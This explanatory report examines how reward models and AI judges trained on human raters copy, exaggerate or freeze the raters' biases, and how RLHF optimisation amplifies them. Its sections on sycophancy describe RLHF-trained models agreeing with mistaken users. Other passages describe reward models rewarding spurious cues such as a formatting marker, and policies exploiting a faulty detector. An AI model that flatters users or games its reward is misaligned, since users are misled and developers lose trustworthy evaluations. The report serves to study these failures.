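# Whether automated judges trained on human raters freeze or amplify the raters' biases

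## What is a distilled judge, and what is in dispute?

A distilled judge is an AI model trained to reproduce the verdicts of a group of people, called raters. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots) constantly need to know which of two answers is better, but most requests have no answer key, and paying people to read every answer would be slow and expensive. So a developer pays a limited number of raters to compare a limited number of answers, then trains a model to predict their choices, which is what distillation means here. The developer uses that model, called an automated judge, for later comparisons. The dispute is about how this training affects the raters' biases.

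### From raters to judge

An early and well-documented case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's reworking of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, an automated judge that reads a prompt and an answer and gives a single score. It then trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, using another 31,000 prompts. In this last step, the reward model scored every answer and no human labels were used.

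Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the model being trained the policy. A developer can repeat the procedure by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. The InstructGPT team noted this possibility, but most of its comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

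A finished judge has other uses. A developer can draw N answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N), without retraining anything, or use the judge to compare finished models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that research on grading and research on reward have been solving the same problem under separate names, since both use software to score how good a text is. The use matters a good deal for bias, though, because a biased judge changes the model itself if it is used for training, but only the model's grade if it is used for grading.

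An AI judge is a language model that states a verdict, often with reasons, rather than giving only a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known prompt that instructs the model to be impartial, explain its comparison briefly, disregard the length and order of the two answers, and finish with A, B or a tie. A developer can use such a prompt without collecting any comparisons, so the judge is not, strictly speaking, distilled from any particular raters. Any bias in its verdicts comes from the language model's earlier training and is hard to trace to a particular panel.

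A fine-tuned AI judge is closer to the reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes training both a conventional reward model and a generative one that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. According to the textbook, many developers now also use AI judges to create preference data, in which case a reward model may learn its preferences from another model, with no rater directly involved.

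### What a 60% preference turns into

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The score difference that fits an observed proportion $P$ is $\ln(P/(1-P))$, called the log odds.

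Suppose a panel compares pairs of equally good answers, one worded more confidently, and picks the more confident one 60% of the time. The matching score difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

Training pushes the reward model towards this figure. For each comparison, the training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If d is the score advantage of confident wording, the average loss over these pairs is $-0.6\ln\sigma(d) - 0.4\ln\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest where σ(d) = 0.6, at d = 0.405. A judge that ignored wording would have d = 0 and an average loss of 0.693, against 0.673 for the biased judge. The neutral judge's loss is slightly higher because it predicts the raters' choices less well, and the formula does not distinguish a preference for good answers from a preference for confident ones.

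If the 0.405 bonus for confident wording adds to the score for content, a hedged answer that would beat its rival 60% of the time on content alone wins only half the time against a more confident-sounding rival. One that would win 70% of the time on content wins about 61%.

The 60% is invented, but some evidence supports the direction of the bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They also chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatic ones, so "confident" is best read here as unhedged rather than emphatic. Automated judges have a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) paired identical answers with different stated confidence scores, and reward models consistently favoured the higher score. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the accuracy of reward models fell by an average of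 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. These tests show that judges mark hedging down, but not how much of that bias they learned from raters. The sections below follow the 0.405 through each stage to see where it could grow, shrink or go out of date.

### Bias and noise

The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement in any such panel is noise, which arises, for example, when raters misread a sentence, get tired, or choose between two answers that are about equally good. Pooling enough judgements cancels out noise but not bias, which is a systematic lean that many raters share or that the same raters repeat.

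In the running example, 100 independent comparisons would give an estimate of the score difference with a standard error of about 0.20, half the size of the bias. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the estimate settles on 0.405 rather than zero. Buying more labels from the same panel therefore makes the judge reproduce the panel's bias more precisely.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a smaller case in which some raters label under sustained strain, which tilts their choices towards a certain style. If a fifth of the labels come from such raters, and strain raises their preference for that style by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference moves from 50% to 53%, and the score difference from zero to about 0.12. This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured the effect in a real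 panel. In their model, averaging does not remove the 3-point shift even when raters neither influence each other nor work under the same conditions, because the errors point the same way. Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to estimate but does not change its expected size. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

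Checking how often raters agree would not catch the bias in the running example either. Two raters drawn at random from the 60% panel would agree on these pairs 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. The 60% figure could come from a panel where every rater leans slightly towards confident wording, or from one where six in ten always choose it and the other four never do. A reward model that learns only from the pooled choices ends up at 0.405 in both cases. "Bias" in this sense describes the pooled judgement, and no individual rater need have made a mistake.

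The distinction also applies to AI judges. The textbook mentions a common way to make their ratings more stable: setting the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's output) to zero. This removes scatter, but if the judge marks hedging down, it will do so more consistently.

### Four claims behind two verbs

Critics say that distillation "freezes" and "amplifies" raters' biases. These verbs cover at least four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

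The mildest claim is that the judge keeps the panel's bias. Its reward gap (the average score of confident answers minus the average score of hedged answers of equal quality) would then be 0.405, the same as the panel's lean. A stronger claim is that the judge exaggerates the bias, with a reward gap of, for example, 0.8. Both claims are about the judge alone, and anyone who has the panel's choices and access to the judge can test them by scoring matched pairs and comparing the gap with 0.405.

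When people say "amplify" they often mean something else, namely that optimisation enlarges the bias in the policy's answers. This can happen even when the judge is a perfect copy of the panel. Give the raters a confident answer and an equally good hedged one, and they pick the hedged one 40% of the time. Give the same pair to a best-of-2 procedure that keeps the higher score, and the hedged answer loses every time, because its score is always 0.405 lower. In training the effect depends on how strongly the developer pushes the policy towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call this optimisation pressure and write it β, with larger β for a harder push. (The textbook gives the same letter to the restraint on the policy, so there a larger β means less pressure.)

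The last claim is that the judge does not change when people do. Raters might grow tired of chatbots that never admit doubt, and their preference for confident wording might drop from 60% to 45%. A judge that nobody retrains would still add 0.405 for confident wording. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the danger arises when a specification of values stops updating from the process it governs.

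The remedies also differ. Recruiting a new panel of raters addresses ageing, but it does nothing about the other three if the new raters share the old panel's bias. Optimising the policy less strongly against the judge limits the damage to the policy but leaves the judge as biased as before. A judge that greatly exaggerates the raters' bias may do little harm if a developer uses it only to compare two models that hedge equally often.

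### The objection and the reply

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the demographics of raters can cause implicit biases "that models then amplify during training". They add that OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its own researchers, which filtered the panel before anyone compared answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT was aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

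Shapira and colleagues explain the mechanism that gives the objection its force, using the case of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. If raters favour the agreeing answer on average, measured in log odds, a reward model fitted to their choices gives agreement a higher average score. Optimisation then moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, so agreement becomes more common. They write that optimisation "can amplify but does not create" the bias, which comes from the preference data. In the running example, a mild preference would have decided only some close calls among the answers a human panel read. The judge turns that preference into a bonus applied to every answer it scores, and no rater is there during training to notice that the policy has stopped hedging.

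The reply is that the judge does have the bias, but that using it is no worse than relying on people. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg are the best-known advocates of the general argument that bias is easier to detect and correct in an algorithm than in human decision-makers. On this view, "freezing" a judge is an advantage. An auditor can have a fixed judge score thousands of pairs of answers that differ only in whether they are hedged, without the fatigue or guessing about the test's purpose that could affect human raters. If the auditor finds a gap of 0.405, the developer can subtract 0.405 from the score of every confidently worded answer in all later comparisons, whereas a training course for 40 contractors could not guarantee such a uniform correction.

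Shapira and colleagues also provide some of the best support for this side. They measured how much public reward models favour agreement by scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and they derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from increasing it. The penalty remains a theoretical result in their paper. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy trained against a faulty detector may exploit its errors. Casper and colleagues classify the selection of raters as a "tractable" problem, one that better methods could address without abandoning RLHF.

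The objectors are describing a judge that nobody has corrected, so their objection is compatible with the reply that somebody could correct the same reward model. The two sides disagree about whether auditors will think to look for the biases that matter (hedging is an easy one to name), whether a correction holds once a policy is trained against the corrected judge, and whether developers will bother to make the correction.

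## Does a judge copy its raters' bias or exaggerate it?

Psychologists studied a version of this question decades before anyone trained a reward model. Clinicians often use several numbers, such as scores on a personality test, to make one prediction, such as whether a patient is psychotic or neurotic. A researcher can imitate a clinician with a formula by fitting a weighted sum of the test scores to the clinician's predictions, without using the true diagnoses. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out when such a formula would predict better than the clinician it imitated. It generally did on the diagnostic task he studied, including when he built the formulas from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

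The formula has the advantage of consistency. A clinician who sees the same scores on Monday and on Friday may give two different answers, and the formula gives one. Split each of the clinician's predictions into the part that the formula reproduces and a remainder. If the remainder has nothing to do with the truth, then the correlations obey

$$r(\text{clinician, truth}) = r(\text{formula, truth}) \times r(\text{clinician, formula})$$

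So if a clinician's predictions correlate 0.30 with the truth and 0.75 with the formula's, the formula's predictions correlate 0.40 with the truth. (If the remainder contains real insight that a weighted sum misses, the formula loses that too, and its advantage shrinks.)

Now suppose the clinician puts too much weight on one test score. Because this bias is systematic, the fitting recovers it at its actual size. But the formula's answers follow that score more closely than the clinician's did, because the scatter is gone. The same equation applies with the favoured score in place of the truth, and a correlation of 0.30 rises to 0.40. The weight on the score hasn't changed, so someone who compared only the correlations would wrongly conclude that the formula had exaggerated the bias.

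In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes cites a 1954 review by Paul Meehl, which found that formulas also beat trained intuition when researchers fit them to the thing they want to predict. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes calls a formula "actuarial" if the researcher fits it to outcomes and "bootstrapping" if the researcher fits it to a judge's predictions. Both kinds did better than human judges. The difference between them is large for bias, because researchers can discover that a clinician's favourite score is worthless by checking it against outcomes, but not by checking it against the clinician's own predictions.

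### Predicting the decision or the outcome

The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the choice of label can even decide the direction in which a bias travels. Their main case is police searches. An officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband (Y) from facts that end up in the record (X), such as age and location, and from facts that do not (U), such as how the person behaved. The officer searches if

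$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, U, R] \ge c - \tau R$$

where c is the normal threshold and R is 1 for black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The number τ measures the officer's bias, because it lowers the threshold for black pedestrians only.

In an invented example, a group of black pedestrians have records that look identical. Half behave nervously, and 20% of those carry contraband. The other half behave calmly, and 4% of those do. An unbiased officer with a search threshold of 10% searches only the nervous half, while an officer who lowers it to 3% searches everybody.

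An algorithm trained on the search results to predict contraband will estimate the group's risk at 20% if the data come from the unbiased officer and at 12% if they come from the biased one. The group looks safer in the biased officer's data because searching everyone adds many people who are carrying nothing. Rambachan and Roth prove this in general (Theorem 1) and call it bias reversal. If the algorithm is instead trained to predict whether the officer would search, it will give 50% for the unbiased officer and 100% for the biased one. Rambachan and Roth also prove (Theorem 2) that when the human decision is the label, the predictions become harsher as the human becomes more biased.

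The bias reverses only if the outcome is known just for people the officer searched, the officer sees something that the record leaves out, and the result of the search is recorded honestly. If the data scientist counts everyone who was not searched as innocent, the algorithm inherits the bias. Rambachan and Roth ran a simulation on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which include over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some searches to imitate officers with different values of τ. As τ rose, fewer black people landed in the top half of predicted risk if the algorithm predicted contraband, and more did if it predicted the search. Since they built the bias into the data using their own threshold rule, the simulation confirms the theory on realistic records but provides little evidence about actual officers.

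Training a judge on raters falls under Theorem 2, because the rater's choice is the label. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model, it had no separate measurement of which answer was better. For some prompts, a developer can get one by checking a sum or running a program against tests, and those labels don't reflect a preference for confident wording. Most advice, summaries and explanations can't be checked this way. There is also no reason to expect a helpful reversal from rater data, because Theorem 1 depends on selection and raters label every pair they receive.

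Theorem 2 gives a direction but no magnitude. An ideal predictor of the officer's decisions would return the officer's actual search rate, and an ideal predictor of the 60% panel would return 60%. Both would copy the raters' bias, so if a judge exaggerates it, something other than the choice of label must be the cause.

### How 53% became 65%

The clearest experiment on exaggeration is in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty people judged whether the average expression in an array of 12 faces, shown for half a second, was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a small bias mostly confined to the first block of trials. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.33% of 300 new arrays as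 more sad.

They suspected that noise in the labels was responsible, so they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Lean towards "more sad" in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
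| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels were random, the network classified every array as "more sad". Glickman and Sharot explain that the network uses a bias in the labels to improve its predictions, and that this helps more when the labels are noisy. If the faces carry no information about the label and 53% of labels are "more sad", the best guess for any array is "more sad", and a network that must pick one label will pick that one every time. It could still estimate the probability accurately at 53%, because the exaggeration happens when that probability is converted into a single label.

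A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole 65%. It assumes that the arrays' true sadness follows a bell curve and that people judge it with random error plus a constant bias towards "sad", both set to match people's actual results (63% accurate, 53% "more sad"). A machine that measured the faces perfectly and always gave the more likely label would then answer "more sad" about 58% of the time. If it measured the faces less precisely, more cases would be close, and the bias would determine more of its answers. Enough imprecision to raise the "more sad" figure to 65% would also leave the machine right about 65% of the time, close to the real network's 66%.

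Confident wording works in the same way. On equally good answers, a reward gap of 0.405 still stands for a 60% preference, but an AI judge with the same information that has to name a winner will name the confident answer every time. (It could get back to 60% by answering at random in proportion to its probabilities, but that would put the noise back.)

In most pairs, however, the two answers are not equally good. The next table assumes that the confident answer has the better content half the time, and that the difference in content varies around zero from pair to pair. The first column gives the standard deviation of that difference, in log odds.

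| Spread of differences in content | Raters choose the confident answer | A judge that must name a winner chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 79% |
| 1 | 58% | 66% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% |

The bias is the same in every row. It distorts verdicts most when the two answers are similar in quality, as is usual when a developer compares two strong models, and hardly at all when one answer is plainly better.

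### What happened to people who worked with the network

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether the network's bias would spread back to people. New participants judged 150 arrays alone and showed no bias (49.9% "more sad"). They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Even their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, shifted from 50.72% "more sad" in the first block to 61.44% in the last.

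A chain of people only showed no such growth. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, calling 54.8% of them more sad, not significantly different from the original 53%. People who worked with this second group did not drift. In two further versions, Glickman and Sharot misled participants about their partner. Participants who believed the network was a person drifted to 55.28%, and those who believed a person's answers came from an AI drifted to 54.6%. So the content of the answers and the AI label each contributed to the drift.

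Working with an algorithm could also make people more accurate. In a separate task, where people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the experimenters measured equally strong effects. A last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, whose pictures of "a financial manager" showed white men 85% of the time. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

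A developer who lets raters see an automated verdict while they label risks biasing the next judge. The raters' new labels could carry some of the current judge's exaggerated bias, and a judge trained on those labels would learn from it. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long the drift lasts, and looking briefly at faces is very different from reading two answers about tax law.

### Reward models and AI judges of text

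*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured biases in judges that developers use, looking at five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to increase the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided.

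Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance, while people clearly disliked jargon and chose that answer 20.9% of the time. The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

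Some of this difference comes from the method of measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often a reward model gave the higher score to the answer with the feature, so even a tiny difference in score counted as a full preference. Suppose a panel's raters choose the answer with the feature 60% of the time when the answers are equally good. A reward model that copied the panel perfectly would score that answer higher 100% of the time, while a majority vote of three raters from the panel would choose it 65% of the time. Removing noise also raises correlations, as it did for the clinicians' formulas. But neither effect can reverse a preference. People chose the longer answer only a third of the time, and a reward model that copied them faithfully would have scored it higher even less often. The reward models' preference for longer answers therefore cannot be an exaggeration of those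 people's preferences.

The figures for sycophancy are harder to interpret. With 100 pairs, human raters could have a real preference for flattery of a few points and still produce a result of about 50%. If AI judges have to pick a winner when the responses are close, they could turn that small preference into something like 80%. The judges' preference for flattery may be independent of the raters', or it may exaggerate a slight human one.

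In other cases the reward models' overall preferences were close to people's. They preferred answers with list formatting 89.5% of the time, much as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They also chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Two judges who each picked the sycophantic answer at random half the time would disagree on 50%. A developer who checked only the average would think that the reward models had copied people's attitude to sycophancy, even though they often disagreed with people about which sycophantic answers were good.

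### Who labelled the training data

The reward models were compared with people other than those whose labels had trained them. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited participants in the United States and Britain through the survey platform Prolific for four of the features, and labelled vagueness themselves. To connect the biases with training, they examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one answer in a pair was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. They describe these as human choices and suggest that ordinary training magnifies such small imbalances.

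AI models made most of the choices. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled each part of the 81,973 pairs in the dataset's first release. People rated 7,221 of them, just under 9%. The list also gives "human" as the source for another 6,709, but the developers labelled those using a rule that a refusal wins if the request is harmful and loses if it is harmless. GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the remaining 59,539. The four reward models used a slightly smaller second release, for which *RM-R1* (2025) gives the same counts of 7,221 and 6,709.

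So these reward models learned mainly from other automated judges, which have biases of their own. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger ones, and suspected a fault in its ratings. *RM-R1* also reports that in about 30% of the dataset, the rejected answers contain a stray formatting marker that the preferred answers lack. A reward model can get those pairs right just by detecting the marker, which doesn't reflect any rater's opinion.

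This weakens *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* as evidence that judges exaggerate their raters' bias. It is still good evidence that popular judges disagree with people about length, jargon and vagueness, and the researchers reduced some of those disagreements with further training. Even compared with the training data, the reward models did not exaggerate the preference for jargon. They favoured it 47.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% in the dataset. A cleaner test would have one panel label both the training pairs and the test pairs, and would compare reward gaps instead of verdicts.

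### What the base model contributes

A reward model is built from a base model, which is a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Some of a judge's biases could come from this earlier training, called pretraining, and be present before training on comparisons begins.

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, give an example of a human bias that presumably nobody set out to teach language models. They showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent. Earlier research had established which facial features people associate with competence, though the association has little or no basis in fact. In 87.83% of cases, GPT-4o picked the face that people would be expected to pick. For three newer models, the rates were 89.00% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 94.33% (GPT-5) and 95.67% (Gemini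 3 Flash Preview).

Lehr and colleagues estimated a rate of 62.65% for people, which would make the models' bias look greatly amplified. But they based this estimate on people's ratings of single faces on a nine-point scale, and they caution that the comparison is not exact. The models also had to pick a winner, so some exaggeration is to be expected. When GPT-4o used the nine-point scale, the facial features explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, compared with under 4% in people's. Some of that gap may reflect how much people's ratings vary for other reasons, because the features explain a larger share of the variation when ratings are less scattered, even if they shift the ratings by the same amount.

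Lehr and colleagues tested finished chatbots, so their results cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, separated these effects by changing only the base model. They began with ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, and had each one score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, which psychologists group under "agency", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, or "communion". One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version ranked "Love"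 highest.

The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way before any reward training, as Christian and colleagues found by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each word as an answer. In all 21 pairings of chat models from the two families, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

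To test whether preference data would remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With the Skywork data, about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two close together. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, still differed from both of the others after that much data.

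The gap was also large in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. They used a method called GRM, which is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this may have preserved the base model's values as well. Two of the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also used GRM, which is another reason not to attribute all of that study's findings to raters.

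These experiments used one-word answers and compared base models with each other, but did not measure what the original raters thought of love and freedom. Preference data about coding and homework probably contains very little about either, so it would do little to offset the base model's leaning. Raters often see hedged and confident answers, so their comparisons should have more influence on how a judge scores hedging.

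A developer could train two base models on the same comparisons to reveal any part of the 0.405 that depends on the base model. This test would miss a preference for confident wording that both base models share, so the developer would also need to train a judge on a version of the data in which, between equally good answers, the more confidently worded one wins exactly half the time. If that judge still scores hedged answers lower, the raters' preference for confident wording cannot be the reason.

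## What happens to the bias when a model is trained to please the judge?

Suppose a judge has copied its raters perfectly and gives confident wording a bonus of exactly 0.405, and a developer now trains a policy against it. The standard training objective, which Shapira and colleagues analyse, balances two aims. The policy should score well, but it should also stay close to the starting policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. In symbols, the policy π should maximise

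$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the judge's score and π_base is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_base) over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from π_base. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away, so β measures optimisation pressure.

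At the best policy, the quantity r − (1/β) ln(π/π_base) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for some answer, shifting a little probability towards that answer would improve the total. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the ideal policy contains nothing new. It gives the same answers as the starting policy, reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$.

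Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies this to any feature of an answer. Let g be 1 for a confidently worded answer and 0 for a hedged one. The share of confident answers then changes by Cov(g, $e^{\beta r}$)/Z, with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. Confident wording becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight. For a yes-or-no feature the result is easiest to read in odds. If p is the share of confident answers before training and p′ the share afterwards,

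$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the confident answers and $m_0$ that of the hedged ones.

If confident wording in the running example is unrelated to everything else the judge rewards, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.405\beta}$, or $1.5^\beta$.

| Optimisation pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Share of confident answers, starting at 30% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
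|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 58 | 96% | 98% | 37% |

The raters' preference is 60% in every cell. A policy that starts at 50% matches it at β = 1 and overshoots it at any higher β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this overshoot as RLHF over-representing the majority. A policy that starts at 30% reaches only 39% at β = 1, because the penalty also pulls it towards its starting point. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this pull as a bias in its own right. The policy that starts at 30% passes the raters' 60% at a β of about 3.1. Below that, it favours confident wording less than the raters do.

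Training can also amplify a much smaller preference. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who use the same formula, strained raters moved a pooled preference from 50% to 53%. A policy that starts at 50% would reach 65% at β = 5 and 77% at β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), so a policy that almost never agrees with a false claim, because it has learned the answer, has almost no agreement to amplify. This holds under modest pressure, but the last column of the table shows that at β = 10 the ideal optimum raises a 1% rate of agreement to 37%.

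### Weak pressure and best-of-N

When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the share of confident answers is approximately

$$p' - p \approx \beta\, p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

In the running example, this gives a rise of 8.5 percentage points at β = 1, while the exact figure is 9.1. Since β and p(1 − p) are never negative, the sign of the reward gap determines the direction of the change. This is the most usable part of the theory because a developer can measure the gap before training.

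Best-of-N has a formula of the same shape. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats N − 1 other draws with probability $U^{N-1}$, and the share of confident answers changes by

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$$

This expression depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of the bonus matters only through its effect on the ranking. If wording alone moved the score, a bonus of 0.001 would do as much as one of 0.405. The procedure would return a hedged answer only when all N draws were hedged, so the share of confident answers would rise from 30% to 51% at N = 2 and to over 99% at N = 16. Differences in content weaken the effect. If content scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.405 raises the share to only 35% at N = 2 and 46% at N = 16. At the KL-penalised optimum, by contrast, the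 odds of a confident answer rise by the same factor however much the content varies.

### How the raters' choices set the sign

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer is confident and the other hedged, provide evidence about the bonus for confidence. Shapira and colleagues summarise these pairs with a single statistic. For the Bradley-Terry model, it is the log odds that the confident answer wins, averaged over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward gap between the confident and hedged answers equals this statistic (Theorem 4). If the confident answer wins 60% of the time in every mixed pair, both are 0.405.

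A simple majority can't replace the statistic. Suppose that one confident answer in ten contains a glaring falsehood. Against a hedged answer, raters choose a sound confident answer 60% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, so they choose the confident answer in 54% of all such pairs. The log odds of that choice are +0.405 when the confident answer is sound and −4.6 when it is false. Because the rare losses are so large, the average is about −0.09, and the judge gives confident answers a lower average score than hedged ones even though raters usually preferred them.

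The same example shows that a group's average score matters less as optimisation gets stronger, because strong optimisation favours whichever group has the highest-scoring answers. Confident answers become rarer only while β is below about 0.1. By β = 1 their share has risen from 30% to 37%, because the false ones have almost disappeared and the sound ones have become more common. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which agreeing answers have the higher average score but a few correcting answers score extremely well. If agreeing answers all score 1, and one correcting answer in twenty scores 5 while the others score 0, a policy that starts out agreeing half the time agrees 53% of the time at β = 0.3 and 25% of the time at β = 1.

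Real choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, for instance when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Theorem 5 allows for some misfit. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap as long as the fitted model is off from the true percentages by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

Whether raters favour agreeable answers depends on who they are and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to rate how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters picked it about 59% of the time in two collections, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in the third, Community Alignment. These figures do not control for answer quality, and agreeing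 with a user who is right is not a fault. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but was slightly below its loss rate in Community Alignment.

### The experiment on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. To some factual questions they added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user told the model its first answer was wrong and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 answers.

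Agreeing with the user had a higher average score than correcting them on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

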